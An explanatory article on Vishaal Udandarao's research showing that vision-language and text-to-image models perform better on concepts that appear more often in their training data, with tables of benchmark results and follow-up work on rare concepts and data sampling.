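# Vishaal Udandarao on how training-data frequency limits zero-shot generalization

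## Udandarao's question and how he counted concepts in training data

Vishaal Udandarao is a machine-learning researcher who studies the data used to train image and text models. His best-known work examines how much a model's performance on a concept depends on that concept appearing in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, from goldfish to brushing teeth, appears in large collections of captioned images. They then compared the counts with how well models recognized, retrieved or generated images of those concepts, and found that scores rose by about the same number of points for each tenfold increase in the count. Some readers concluded that AI progress was about to stall, since nobody can keep multiplying the data by ten. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends partly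 on how reliable the counts are.

Udandarao graduated in computer science from IIIT Delhi in 2020 and worked for a year as a software engineer at Myntra, an online retailer in Bengaluru. According to his January 2026 CV, he finished an MPhil in machine learning at Cambridge in 2022 and began his PhD that October. Matthias Bethge at the University of Tübingen and Samuel Albanie at Cambridge and Google DeepMind jointly supervise his PhD. Both of his PhD internships dealt with data curation, which means choosing and preparing training examples. He worked on vision-language models at Google DeepMind in Zürich in 2024, and on models that answer spoken questions at Apple in 2025. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues published the Apple results as *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*. In April 2026 he described himself on his website as a final-year student looking for an industry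 job in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large dataset.

### CLIP and the two meanings of "zero-shot"

Older image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned instead from 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. One of CLIP's two neural networks turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for a text. Each training step uses 32,768 image-text pairs to adjust both networks, moving each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other 32,767 texts.

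A model trained this way can sort images into classes without any labelled examples. The user writes each class name, usually in a short sentence such as "A photo of a tench", and the text network computes an embedding for each sentence. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between the image's embedding and each sentence's embedding. It rescales these similarities, converts them into probabilities, and picks the most probable class. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, matching ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled images.

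Text-to-image models produce an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, the best known of those in the 2024 study, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. These models also learn from captioned images, and users also ask them to draw things they weren't specifically trained to draw.

Researchers describe both abilities as "zero-shot", a term that used to have a stricter meaning. In late-2000s computer vision, a zero-shot test used categories missing from the training data. For example, a system trained on horses and tigers might be asked to identify a zebra from a description. Radford and colleagues said they were using the term more broadly, for datasets the model had not trained on. Under this broader meaning, a goldfish test counts as zero-shot even if CLIP saw many goldfish during training.

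Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. They added to the query list every missing entry from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the names of the test classes were among the search terms for the training data. OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outsiders could not see how many examples of each class the search had found.

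In their NeurIPS talk on the 2024 paper, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues traced the looser usage to the growth of training sets, from small collections whose contents researchers knew to web-scale ones whose contents nobody knows. They had raised the same doubt in *Pre-training Concept Frequency is predictive of CLIP Zero-shot Performance*, a short workshop paper on CLIP alone, where they pointed out that the training data probably held many samples of the supposedly unseen concepts. They therefore asked whether the test concepts were already in the training data, how often they appeared, and whether that frequency predicts how well a model does.

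### An earlier clue from rotated and noisy images

Udandarao had come across a link between data and performance the year before, in a study of a narrower skill. In *Visual data-type understanding does not emerge from scaling vision-language models* (2023), Udandarao, Burg and colleagues asked whether models can tell what has happened to an image as well as what it shows. They used "visual data-type" to mean a property of an image's appearance or arrangement, such as blur, a rotation to the left, added noise or a cartoon style. They defined 27 data-types in four categories: geometric, pixel, style and semantic (which includes replacing a single animal with several).

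The researchers generated 50 pictures of animals from ten species and produced all 27 versions of each, which gave 1,350 images. They made another 1,250 images from real photographs, covering 25 of the types. The researchers then tested 39 models from 13 families, with between 100 million and 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scored them by "informedness". For blur, this is the share of blurred images that a model labels as blurred, minus the share of other images that it mislabels as blurred. Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1.

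The best CLIP-like model averaged 0.47 on the generated images and 0.50 on the natural ones. The best model built around a large language model scored only 0.22 and 0.25, although such models were newer and often far larger. When the task was to name the animal instead, the average across models was 0.89. Models did reasonably well on cartoons and pencil sketches but badly on rotation and noise, which are much simpler to produce. Size helped little. IDEFICS, with 80 billion parameters, did clearly worse than a CLIP model with about 100 million. Udandarao and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and estimated that a usable level, above 0.7, would take more than a trillion parameters. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested and applies to the models of 2023, but the lack of improvement within the tested range is clear.

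To find out why, they looked at LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images on which CLIP models train. They counted the captions that mentioned each data-type, checked 100 of the matching images by hand to see what share showed it, and multiplied the count by that share. This estimate of abundance correlated with the models' average scores at 0.56 for the generated images and 0.49 for the natural ones. The correlation is loose and covers only 27 types. CLIP's image embeddings also group pictures by animal and mostly don't reflect how the picture looks, which could also explain the scores.

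Further training gave some support to the data explanation. The researchers trained CLIP further on images whose captions named eight of the data-types. In one version, with the image network held fixed, CLIP's score on those eight rose from 0.45 to 0.78, while its score on the 19 types left out of the training rose only from 0.46 to 0.47.

### Counting a concept, step by step

The 2024 study applied the same idea to objects, scenes and actions, with a more careful count. It covered five public datasets. The names of CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M give their approximate sizes in millions of image-caption pairs. The fifth, LAION-Aesthetics, was used to train the text-to-image models. The captions vary a good deal between datasets. CC-3M's makers removed proper nouns, YFCC-15M uses what Flickr members wrote about their own photographs, and the LAION captions are the alt texts that website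 owners enter as a stand-in for an image.

Udandarao and colleagues drew their concepts from 27 test sets, then looked for them in the training data. Seventeen of the sets were for classification, two for matching images with captions and eight for image generation. Every class name in the classification sets became a concept, as did every noun in the captions and prompts of the other sets, so "A man is wearing a hat" yielded "man" and "hat". They dropped ambiguous concepts and those with fewer than five test samples, which left 4,029.

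One of these is "tench", a freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers first searched for it in the captions. They used spaCy, a language-processing tool, to pick out the nouns in every caption and reduce words to their base form, so that "tenches" became "tench". They then built an index that listed, for each word, every caption containing it, so they could find "tench" with a single look-up. For a concept of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept only the captions that appeared on every list.

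Images have no words to look up, so the researchers used RAM++, a model that takes an image and a list of concepts and estimates the probability that each concept is present. They had considered CLIP itself and an object detector called OWL-v2, but both did poorly on fine distinctions, such as those between closely related species. To help RAM++, they had GPT-4 write a description of each concept. The description of the tench mentions a greenish or brownish body, reddish fins, small scales and a pair of barbels near the mouth. The researchers counted an image as showing a tench if RAM++ gave a probability of at least 0.7. They had also tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, but these let in too many images that did not fit, and the researchers preferred missing some true cases to accepting false ones.

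The last step was to intersect the two lists, so that a pair counted only if the concept appeared in both the image and the caption. A photograph of a tench captioned "my best catch this year" would not count, nor would a picture of an empty lake captioned "tench fishing at dawn." The reasoning is that a model like CLIP can learn to connect a word with a sight only where both are present. For LAION-400M, the tagging took 2,070 hours on a single GPU machine, and the caption index took 7,200 hours on a single CPU machine.

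### Where the counts go wrong

Many words have more than one meaning, and the caption index puts all of a word's meanings under one entry. Radford and colleagues had already run into this ambiguity with "crane", which names two ImageNet classes, a machine and a bird, and with "boxer", a dog that CLIP could mistake for an athlete. In the 2024 study, the problem was worst for common words such as "watch", "bear", "fly" and "park". The image tags can correct some of the resulting errors, provided that GPT-4 described the intended meaning.

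Matching exact words misses some examples of a concept and picks up false ones. A caption that gives only the Latin name, *Tinca tinca*, does not count towards "tench". A search that looks up "Boston" and "terrier" separately also finds a caption about another breed of terrier on a walk through Boston, and the count depends on RAM++ to exclude that pair.

RAM++ also makes mistakes, and some of the descriptions cannot have helped it much. The one for the 1993 Volvo 240 Sedan lists the engine size and gearbox options, which are not visible in an ordinary photograph of the car. The strict threshold also makes the method miss genuine examples, so a count of zero does not prove that a concept was absent. For this reason, Udandarao and colleagues left the zeros out of their main analysis. One of their results suggests that this was the right choice. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly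 classified 47% of the test images for concepts with a count of zero, slightly more than for concepts with a count between one and ten. Either the search had missed examples or the model had generalized from related concepts, and the count does not show which.

Random errors of this sort would mostly make a relation between frequency and performance harder to detect. A systematic error could create a false one, because RAM++ is itself an image-recognition model. If a bird is hard to tell from its relatives, RAM++ may miss it in the training images and CLIP may misclassify it in the test. The bird would then have a low count and a low score, regardless of how often it really appeared in the training data. However, the trend remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with counts from the captions alone, which don't depend on RAM++.

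### Captions that do not match their images

Udandarao and colleagues also used the two lists to measure how often an image and its caption were unrelated. They called a pair misaligned if none of the concepts in the image appeared in the caption. As a check, they looked through 200 random pairs per dataset and marked those where the caption was irrelevant to the image.

| Dataset | No concept in common (automatic count) | Irrelevant caption (human check) |
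|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | none reported |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

Even the lowest share amounts to about 22 million pairs. YFCC-15M does worst because Flickr users tend to describe the occasion of a photograph rather than what is in it. Counting concepts from that dataset's captions alone would include many examples whose images do not show the concept.

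The automatic and human figures agree well. Every difference in the table is within the margin of error for a sample of 200, which is roughly 3.5 to 7 percentage points at these rates. But the check compares only overall shares. The method and the human readers may have flagged different pairs, and the check did not test the count for any single concept, so the figure for "tench" could be far off even where the dataset's total is about right.

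## The relation between concept frequency and performance

Udandarao and colleagues compared their concept counts with the scores of 34 models. Ten were CLIP models that earlier projects had trained on CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M. The other 24 were text-to-image models with 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters. The researchers compared these models' scores with the counts from LAION-Aesthetics.

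The CLIP models performed classification and retrieval. Classification was scored by the percentage of images the models classified correctly. In retrieval, the models searched for the image that matched a caption, or the caption that matched an image. The main retrieval score, Recall@10, is the share of searches that return the right item among the first ten results.

Some concepts appear once in a dataset and others hundreds of thousands of times, so the researchers plotted frequency on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the frequency by the same amount. They grouped concepts of similar frequency into bins, dropped the bins that held very few concepts, and averaged the scores in each remaining bin. In all 16 main plots, the averages rose roughly in a straight line. The CLIP results showed the same pattern when the researchers changed the wording of the prompts.

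### The formula and a worked example

A straight line on this scale has the equation

*p* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*

Here *p* is performance in percentage points, *f* is the concept frequency, *a* is the predicted performance for a concept with a single example, and *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in frequency adds. Solving for the frequency gives

*f* = 10^((*p* − *a*)/*b*)

A gain of Δ points therefore takes 10^(Δ/*b*) times as many examples. If *b* is 10 and a concept has 100 examples, the next three gains of ten points take 900, 9,000 and 90,000 more examples, respectively. This is the "exponential data" in the paper's title. The equation can only describe part of the frequency range, since accuracy cannot go above 100%.

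The researchers also reported average classification accuracy for concepts in each frequency range. The table gives their figures for six of the ten CLIP models. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that splits an image into square patches. The letter after it is the model's size (base or large), and the number is the patch width in pixels. The last column is the rise in accuracy from the 1–10 range to the 1,000–10,000 range, divided by three.

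| Training data and model | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% | 9.1 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 10.5 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% | 7.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% | 6.2 |
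| LAION-400M, ViT-B-32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 6.2 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 |

The accuracy of ViT-B-32 trained on LAION-400M rises from 46.4% to 65.0% over three tenfold increases in concept frequency, or about 6.2 points per step. At that rate, 20 more points would take 10^(20/6.2), or roughly 1,700 times as many examples. This estimate is rough because the steps are unequal, at 4.1, 5.4 and 9.0 points. The same gain would take 160 times as many examples if every step matched the last one, and more than 70,000 times as many if every step matched the first.

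### Rare concepts do better in larger datasets

Concept frequency "determines" performance, according to the paper's subtitle, but a concept's own count isn't the only factor. On concepts with 1–10 examples, the ViT-B-16 model scores 12.0% when trained on CC-3M and 52.1% when trained on LAION-400M. The LAION-400M model's score on these rare concepts is also higher than the CC-3M model's 39.2% on concepts with thousands of examples.

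LAION-400M is about 130 times as large as CC-3M, so a concept with five examples in the small dataset might have around 650 in the large one. At the slope within CC-3M, this increase would add about 19 points, but the result in the 100–1,000 column of the LAION-400M row is 49 points higher than in the 1–10 column of the CC-3M row. The other 30 points may come from what the model learned from the rest of the larger dataset, such as examples of other birds when the test is on a rare bird.

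This comparison has several weaknesses. Each column covers different concepts in different rows, because a concept that is rare in CC-3M may be common in LAION-400M. The models also came from different projects, which trained them differently. The strict counting method also misses examples. If it catches only one in a hundred pictures of an obscure bird, a count of five in LAION-400M would represent 500 pictures.

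The same problem affects the concepts with a count of zero. Udandarao and colleagues wrote that these concepts score significantly lower than the others, but the table clearly shows this only for the smaller datasets. The researchers also redrew their plots with the zero-count concepts included and found that the trend remained.

Udandarao and his colleagues left open how model size affects the slope. Size appears to make little difference across the three LAION-400M models, at least over this range. ViT-L-14 has nearly three times as many parameters as ViT-B-32 and scores about 12 points higher in every column, but gains almost the same amount per tenfold increase in concept frequency. With 1–10 examples, it does better than ViT-B-32 does with 100–1,000. Not all of this advantage comes from size, because ViT-L-14 also divides images into finer patches. ViT-B-16, which is about as large as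 ViT-B-32 but uses finer patches, scores about six points higher than ViT-B-32.

### Weaker evidence for image generation

The text-to-image models produced four images for each prompt. The main score was an automatic rating of how attractive the images looked, which is a poor test of whether a model can depict a concept, since an attractive image can show the wrong thing. A second automatic score used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its prompt. However, CLIP itself does worse on rare concepts, so a low score may reflect CLIP's error rather than a poor match. Both scores rose with concept frequency, but the trend was less pronounced than for the CLIP models. The researchers attributed this to the high frequency of most concepts in the prompts.

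They also used human ratings from HEIM, an existing evaluation of text-to-image models, but the trends in these ratings were inconsistent. They therefore ran a small study on public figures. They took 50,000 names from Wikidata, found about 10,000 of them in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, and chose 360 people across the range of frequencies. Stable Diffusion generated a "headshot" of each. Six volunteers compared the results with real photographs and answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" when asked whether the image accurately depicted the prompt.

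Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of frequency. Unlike the attractiveness score, this study measures recognizable content directly. But it covers one model and one kind of concept, and only a tenth of the images had more than one rater.

### Checks on the trend

A dataset with many pictures of goldfish is also more likely to contain one that closely resembles a test picture, so near-copies of test images could explain the trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and removed the 50 million images most similar to the test data, using a pruning method from Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million pairs did much worse overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The pruning measured similarity to ImageNet's validation images, so it may have left near-copies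 of images from the other test sets.

The second check used SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million computer-generated images with computer-generated captions. Its makers chose the concepts, so their frequencies differ from those on the web. The trend appeared here too, but this does not mean that it holds when all concepts are equally common. In their NeurIPS talk, Udandarao and colleagues noted that even datasets built to be balanced keep a long tail of rare concepts, partly because images of one concept often contain others, as images of woodpeckers often contain trees.

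The researchers also tested two variants of CLIP's training method that were meant to improve generalization. SLIP adds a task in which the model matches altered copies of the same image, and CyCLIP adds a penalty for inconsistent similarities between images and texts. Models trained with either variant showed the same trend.

The one exception to the trend was in CC-3M and CC-12M, where accuracy dipped for some concepts with more than 10,000 examples. The researchers suggested that this was because very common words often have several meanings and are often broad. "Dog", for instance, covers many breeds that look quite different, so the score depends heavily on which dogs are in the test. Scores also varied more among the most common concepts than among moderately common ones.

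### What a correlation across concepts can show

Averaging within bins makes the trend look tighter than it is for individual concepts. Suppose accuracy rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in frequency, individual concepts typically lie 25 points above or below the trend line, and their frequencies typically differ from the average by a factor of ten. The correlation across individual concepts would be about 0.23, but averages over hundreds of concepts would fall almost exactly on the line.

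*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between how often an ImageNet class appears in LAION-400M and how accurately ViT-B-32 recognizes it. The rarest classes were mostly plants, animals and fungi that take an expert to identify, and the model did well on some of them. The log-linear trend therefore predicts average performance across many concepts well, but it is unreliable for any single concept.

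The correlation also does not prove that frequency causes the difference in performance. Many of the rarest concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' list are bird species and aircraft variants, which look much like other classes in the same test. They might be harder to recognize even with as many examples as "dog" has. Neither removing similar images nor using synthetic ones rules this out. A direct test would train several models on datasets that differ only in the number of examples of one concept. Udandarao's earlier work on rotated and noisy images came closer to such a test. It showed that examples can cause improvement, since further training on certain data-types raised CLIP's scores on them, but it did not measure how quickly the benefit of each extra example shrinks.

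The researchers offer no theory of why the trend is log-linear. Without one, it is hard to know whether the trend would hold at frequencies beyond those they measured, or for models that learn differently.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The 2024 paper analyzed concepts one at a time, although most real images contain several. Its 4,029 concepts can form about 8.1 million pairs, far too many for a dataset to include each one often. A model doesn't need examples of every pair if it can combine what it has learned about each concept, an ability called compositional generalization.

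Two studies of this question seem to disagree. The more optimistic one, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), applied the 2024 counting method to the two retrieval test sets to find items whose objects all appeared in the training data but never all together. Such items made up 17% to 44% of the searches for an image by its caption, depending on the dataset. CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for images, and slightly worse when searching for captions.

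Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success from the frequencies of the separate objects. They used the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. A rare object lowers this mean sharply: objects with 100 and 10,000 examples have a geometric mean of 1,000, compared with an ordinary average of 5,050. The choice reflects the idea that a search for two objects succeeds only if the model recognizes both. They fitted their predictions to this mean rather than its logarithm, so the result supports the importance of frequency but doesn't test the log-linear formula.

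"New" has a loose meaning here. A caption with three objects counts as new if the three never appeared together, even if every pair of them did. The counting method may also have missed some training images that showed the whole combination.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often words appear together in LAION-400M captions compared with chance. If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, that is ten times the expected rate. The logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how common a pair is after accounting for how common each word is.

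Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet class with some other object, and tested whether CLIP could identify the class. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must be based on averages over groups of images, since CLIP is either right or wrong on each image. The accuracy gap was only slightly smaller in larger models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models to 13.4 in the largest.

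The image generator may have drawn odd pairs badly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.75.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Wiedemer and colleagues' test, the caption names the objects, so recognizing any of them helps to find the image. In Qu and Xie's test, only one object is the right answer. Another object in the image can hint at that answer if the two often appear together, or distract from it if they rarely do. Wiedemer and colleagues also used everyday scenes and compared combinations seen at least once with those never seen, whereas Qu and Xie compared the extremes of a wide range. CLIP can evidently recognize familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably when the combination is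 unusual.

Both studies tested existing models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained their own for *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, so they could change the data and keep the rest of the training the same. They asked, for instance, whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats can recognize a sketch of a dog. When the training data included sketches of some classes and images in a variety of other styles, CLIP recognized 28.1% of the sketches of the remaining classes. It recognized 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of those classes.

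Training on some sketches did not always help. A model trained on the other styles but no sketches from this collection scored 30.1%, slightly more than the 28.1% for the model that had seen sketches of some classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. So the benefit of extra examples depends on which examples are added as well as how many.

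### Which color belongs to which shape

A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same colors and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere, so telling them apart requires connecting each property to the right object, which is called binding. Wiedemer and colleagues did not test binding, and they warned that their results might not extend to it.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested nine CLIP models on synthetic images and found that the models' accuracy fell steadily as the share of bindings they had seen in training decreased. They also found a flaw in ARO VG-A, an existing test in which a model must choose between a correct caption and one with its attributes swapped. The bindings in the correct captions appeared in COCO, a common training set, 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped ones, so a model could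 score well by choosing the more familiar phrase.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the cause inside CLIP's embeddings. A simple classifier trained on the image embeddings identified the objects in a scene with 96% accuracy, so the embeddings contain the information. But CLIP does not seem to encode combinations of properties by a general rule. The researchers trained a small network to predict the embeddings from lists of colors, shapes and other properties, but its predictions for new combinations were too poor to identify the objects reliably, with accuracy never above 20% for CLIP's image embeddings. If the image and text networks each encode combinations case by case, there is no reason to expect their embeddings to match for a combination that neither saw in training.

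Uselis and colleagues then trained small models of the same general design from scratch on artificial scenes. These models did learn to bind properties in new combinations, but only after seeing a large share of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half. With 125,000, their accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share they had seen rose from 30% to 40%, or from 37,500 to 50,000 objects.

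## Rare concepts and ways to learn them from less data

Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in training data follow a long-tailed distribution. A small number of concepts appeared very often, while over two-thirds had almost negligible counts relative to the size of each dataset. Collecting more web data does little for the rare concepts. Accuracy rises six points with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency, so doubling a dataset adds less than two points.

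Combining datasets may not help much either, because the same concepts tend to be rare in each of them. The correlation between concept counts in two datasets ranged from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. The researchers attributed this to the datasets' common source, the internet. If they correlated raw counts, however, the most common concepts would dominate the result, so the figures would be weaker evidence about rare concepts than about common ones.

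### Let It Wag!, a test of rare concepts

To measure how models do on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a classification test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. Many are birds, such as Cassin's finch, or aircraft, such as the A310. Others are snakes, dog breeds, plants and household objects, such as letter openers and ladles. The median count is 97.5, or about one image-text pair in four million, but a few concepts are much more common, including partridge and bank swallow, with 9,489 examples each. The researchers wrote that they had removed concepts with a count of zero, yet they listed three such concepts in the final test, including the red-necked grebe.

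They collected photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing, and kept only those from after January 2023 to limit overlap with existing training sets. They then used an image-recognition network to help remove outliers and near-duplicates. They checked the remaining images by hand, removed more duplicates and gave every concept the same number of images. The test has about 130,000 images, or roughly 450 per concept.

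All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. In the full results, 26 of them lose more than 20 percentage points, and one falls from 57.8% to 21.0%, although the text of the paper gives the drop as up to 20 points. The table shows some of these results. CommonPool is the collection from which DataComp's makers selected their dataset, and DataComp-DFN is a version selected by a trained filter.

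| Training data | Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ViT-B-16 | 17.1% | 3.0% | 14 |
| CommonPool | ViT-B-16 | 57.8% | 21.0% | 37 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 67.0% | 39.1% | 28 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B-16 | 70.2% | 44.2% | 26 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG-14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 17 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B-16 | 76.2% | 56.6% | 20 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H-14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 12 |

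The best model, in the last row, has the smallest gap. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with 1.58 additional points on Let It Wag!, so stronger models are catching up on rare concepts. Part of this is expected, since a model that already scores 80% on ImageNet has less room to improve there.

Larger models and better data filtering can also raise the score. The two ViT-B-16 models trained on LAION data differ by 5 points, although LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the largest scores 19 points higher than ViT-B-16. ViT-B-16 scores 12 points higher when trained on data selected by the DataComp-DFN filter than when trained on LAION-2B.

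Image generators also have trouble with these rare concepts. The researchers had three models generate images of the 25 rarest concepts in the test and 25 of the most frequent, and searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match to each generated image. The closest photograph showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare group, depending on the model. Stable Diffusion generated the wrong bird for "Chuck-will's-widow" and did not produce a recognizable ocarina.

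Some of the gap between the two classification tests could arise because Let It Wag! contains many similar birds and aircraft, which may be harder to recognize regardless of frequency. The counts come only from LAION-400M, and a concept that is rare there may be more common in the private datasets used to train some of the 40 models.

### Balancing the concepts in each batch

In the 2024 paper, Udandarao and colleagues suggested several remedies, including synthetic images and a better order of training examples, but did not test any. Some of the same researchers later tried choosing the examples in each training step by concept. For *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (CVPR 2026), Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues started with 128 million image-text pairs from DataComp. They used RAM++ to tag the images with concepts from a list of 19,261. A second model then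 tried to locate each tagged concept in the image, which removed some false tags, and a third wrote a new caption for every image.

At each step, the method draws 20,480 pairs at random and keeps 4,096 of them for training. It fills the batch one pair at a time, always taking the pair with the highest score. Each concept *c* in an image contributes

(*t* − *n*)/*t* + 1/*F*

where *t* is the target number of appearances in the batch, *n* is the number so far, and *F* is how often the concept appears in the larger draw. The first term favors concepts that are still short of their target, and the second favors rare ones. An image's score is the average over its concepts. Once a concept reaches its target, the method rejects all remaining images that contain it.

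Suppose the draw has five pictures of dogs, two of cats and one of a tench, and the batch has room for four pictures. With a target of two pictures for each concept, the scores change as follows.

| Pick | Dog | Cat | Tench | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Tench |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | none left | Cat |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | none left | Dog |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | none left | Cat |

A random choice would miss the tench half the time and contain two or three dogs on average. In the actual experiments, balanced batches contained about 1.5 times as many different concepts as random ones.

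Ghosh and colleagues trained each model on 128 million samples, counting repeats, with either random or balanced batches. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-text pair separately.

| Model and captions | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, balanced | Let It Wag!, random | Let It Wag!, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 17.3% | 21.9% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| CLIP, rewritten | 21.7% | 26.7% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
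| SigLIP, original | 17.2% | 24.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| SigLIP, rewritten | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Balancing helped in every case, but scores on rare concepts remained very low, partly because training was short, at about a hundredth of the samples OpenAI used for CLIP. Filtering the data first helped rare concepts more than balancing did. When the researchers kept only the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best, CLIP reached 10.7% on Let It Wag! with random batches and 12.7% with balanced ones.

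For retrieval, they used a simpler rule that keeps the images with the most concepts, since retrieval tests tend to use images of busy scenes. The share of searches that ranked the right item first rose from 12.9% to 16.4% for CLIP with the original captions, and from 32.6% to 41.6% with the rewritten ones. The new captions alone therefore helped more than the selection rule.

The method keeps only a fifth of the samples it draws, so it must go through the dataset five times to collect as many training samples as random sampling gets in one pass. In a run ten times as long, balanced batches reached a given ImageNet accuracy with up to 3.2 times less training. The advantage shrank slightly once both methods had repeated the data many times. Ghosh and colleagues did not test the method at the scale of the leading models. The tagging also takes a lot of computation, although other projects can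 reuse the tags.

### Showing rare images more often

An independent group in the Netherlands took a similar approach without a list of concepts. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted the training images into 50,000 clusters by visual similarity, then merged clusters that were nearly the same. Their method, DynamiCS, decides how many samples to draw from each cluster. If cluster *i* has *c*ᵢ images and one pass through the data uses *T* samples, its share is

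*S*ᵢ = *T* · *c*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ^α

Every image has the same chance of selection when α is 1, while every cluster supplies the same number of samples when α is 0. The researchers chose 0.2, which worked best in a small trial. At that setting, a cluster with a million images supplies only about four times as many samples as one with a thousand. If a small cluster's share exceeds its size, some of its images appear more than once. The method draws a new selection for each pass, so it eventually uses many different images from the large clusters.

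Liang and colleagues separated the effects of these two features by training four ViT-B-16 models on DataComp-DFN for the same number of samples.

| Selection | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, fixed | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random half, redrawn each pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Cluster shares, fixed | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| Cluster shares, redrawn each pass (DynamiCS) | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Most of the gain on rare concepts comes from the cluster shares. The result also held on LAION-400M, where the score on Let It Wag! rose from 31.9% with random selection to 42.1% with DynamiCS. In the 2024 results, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added 5 points with five times the data. At that rate, a 10-point gain would take about 25 times as much data, though this estimate is rough because the models came from different training runs.

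DynamiCS reached 52.0% on Let It Wag! in July 2026 with four times as much training, the best of that paper's scores on the test. OpenAI's CLIP of the same design scores 37.9% and took about 36 times as many GPU hours to train. HQ-CLIP, a 2025 model trained on machine-written captions, does nearly as well as DynamiCS on ImageNet but scores only 38.2% on Let It Wag!. Two ViT-B-16 models trained on much larger collections had already scored higher in the 2024 results, at 52.9% and 56.6%, and the far larger ViT-H-14 had reached 71.9%.

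### Are birds and aircraft simply harder?

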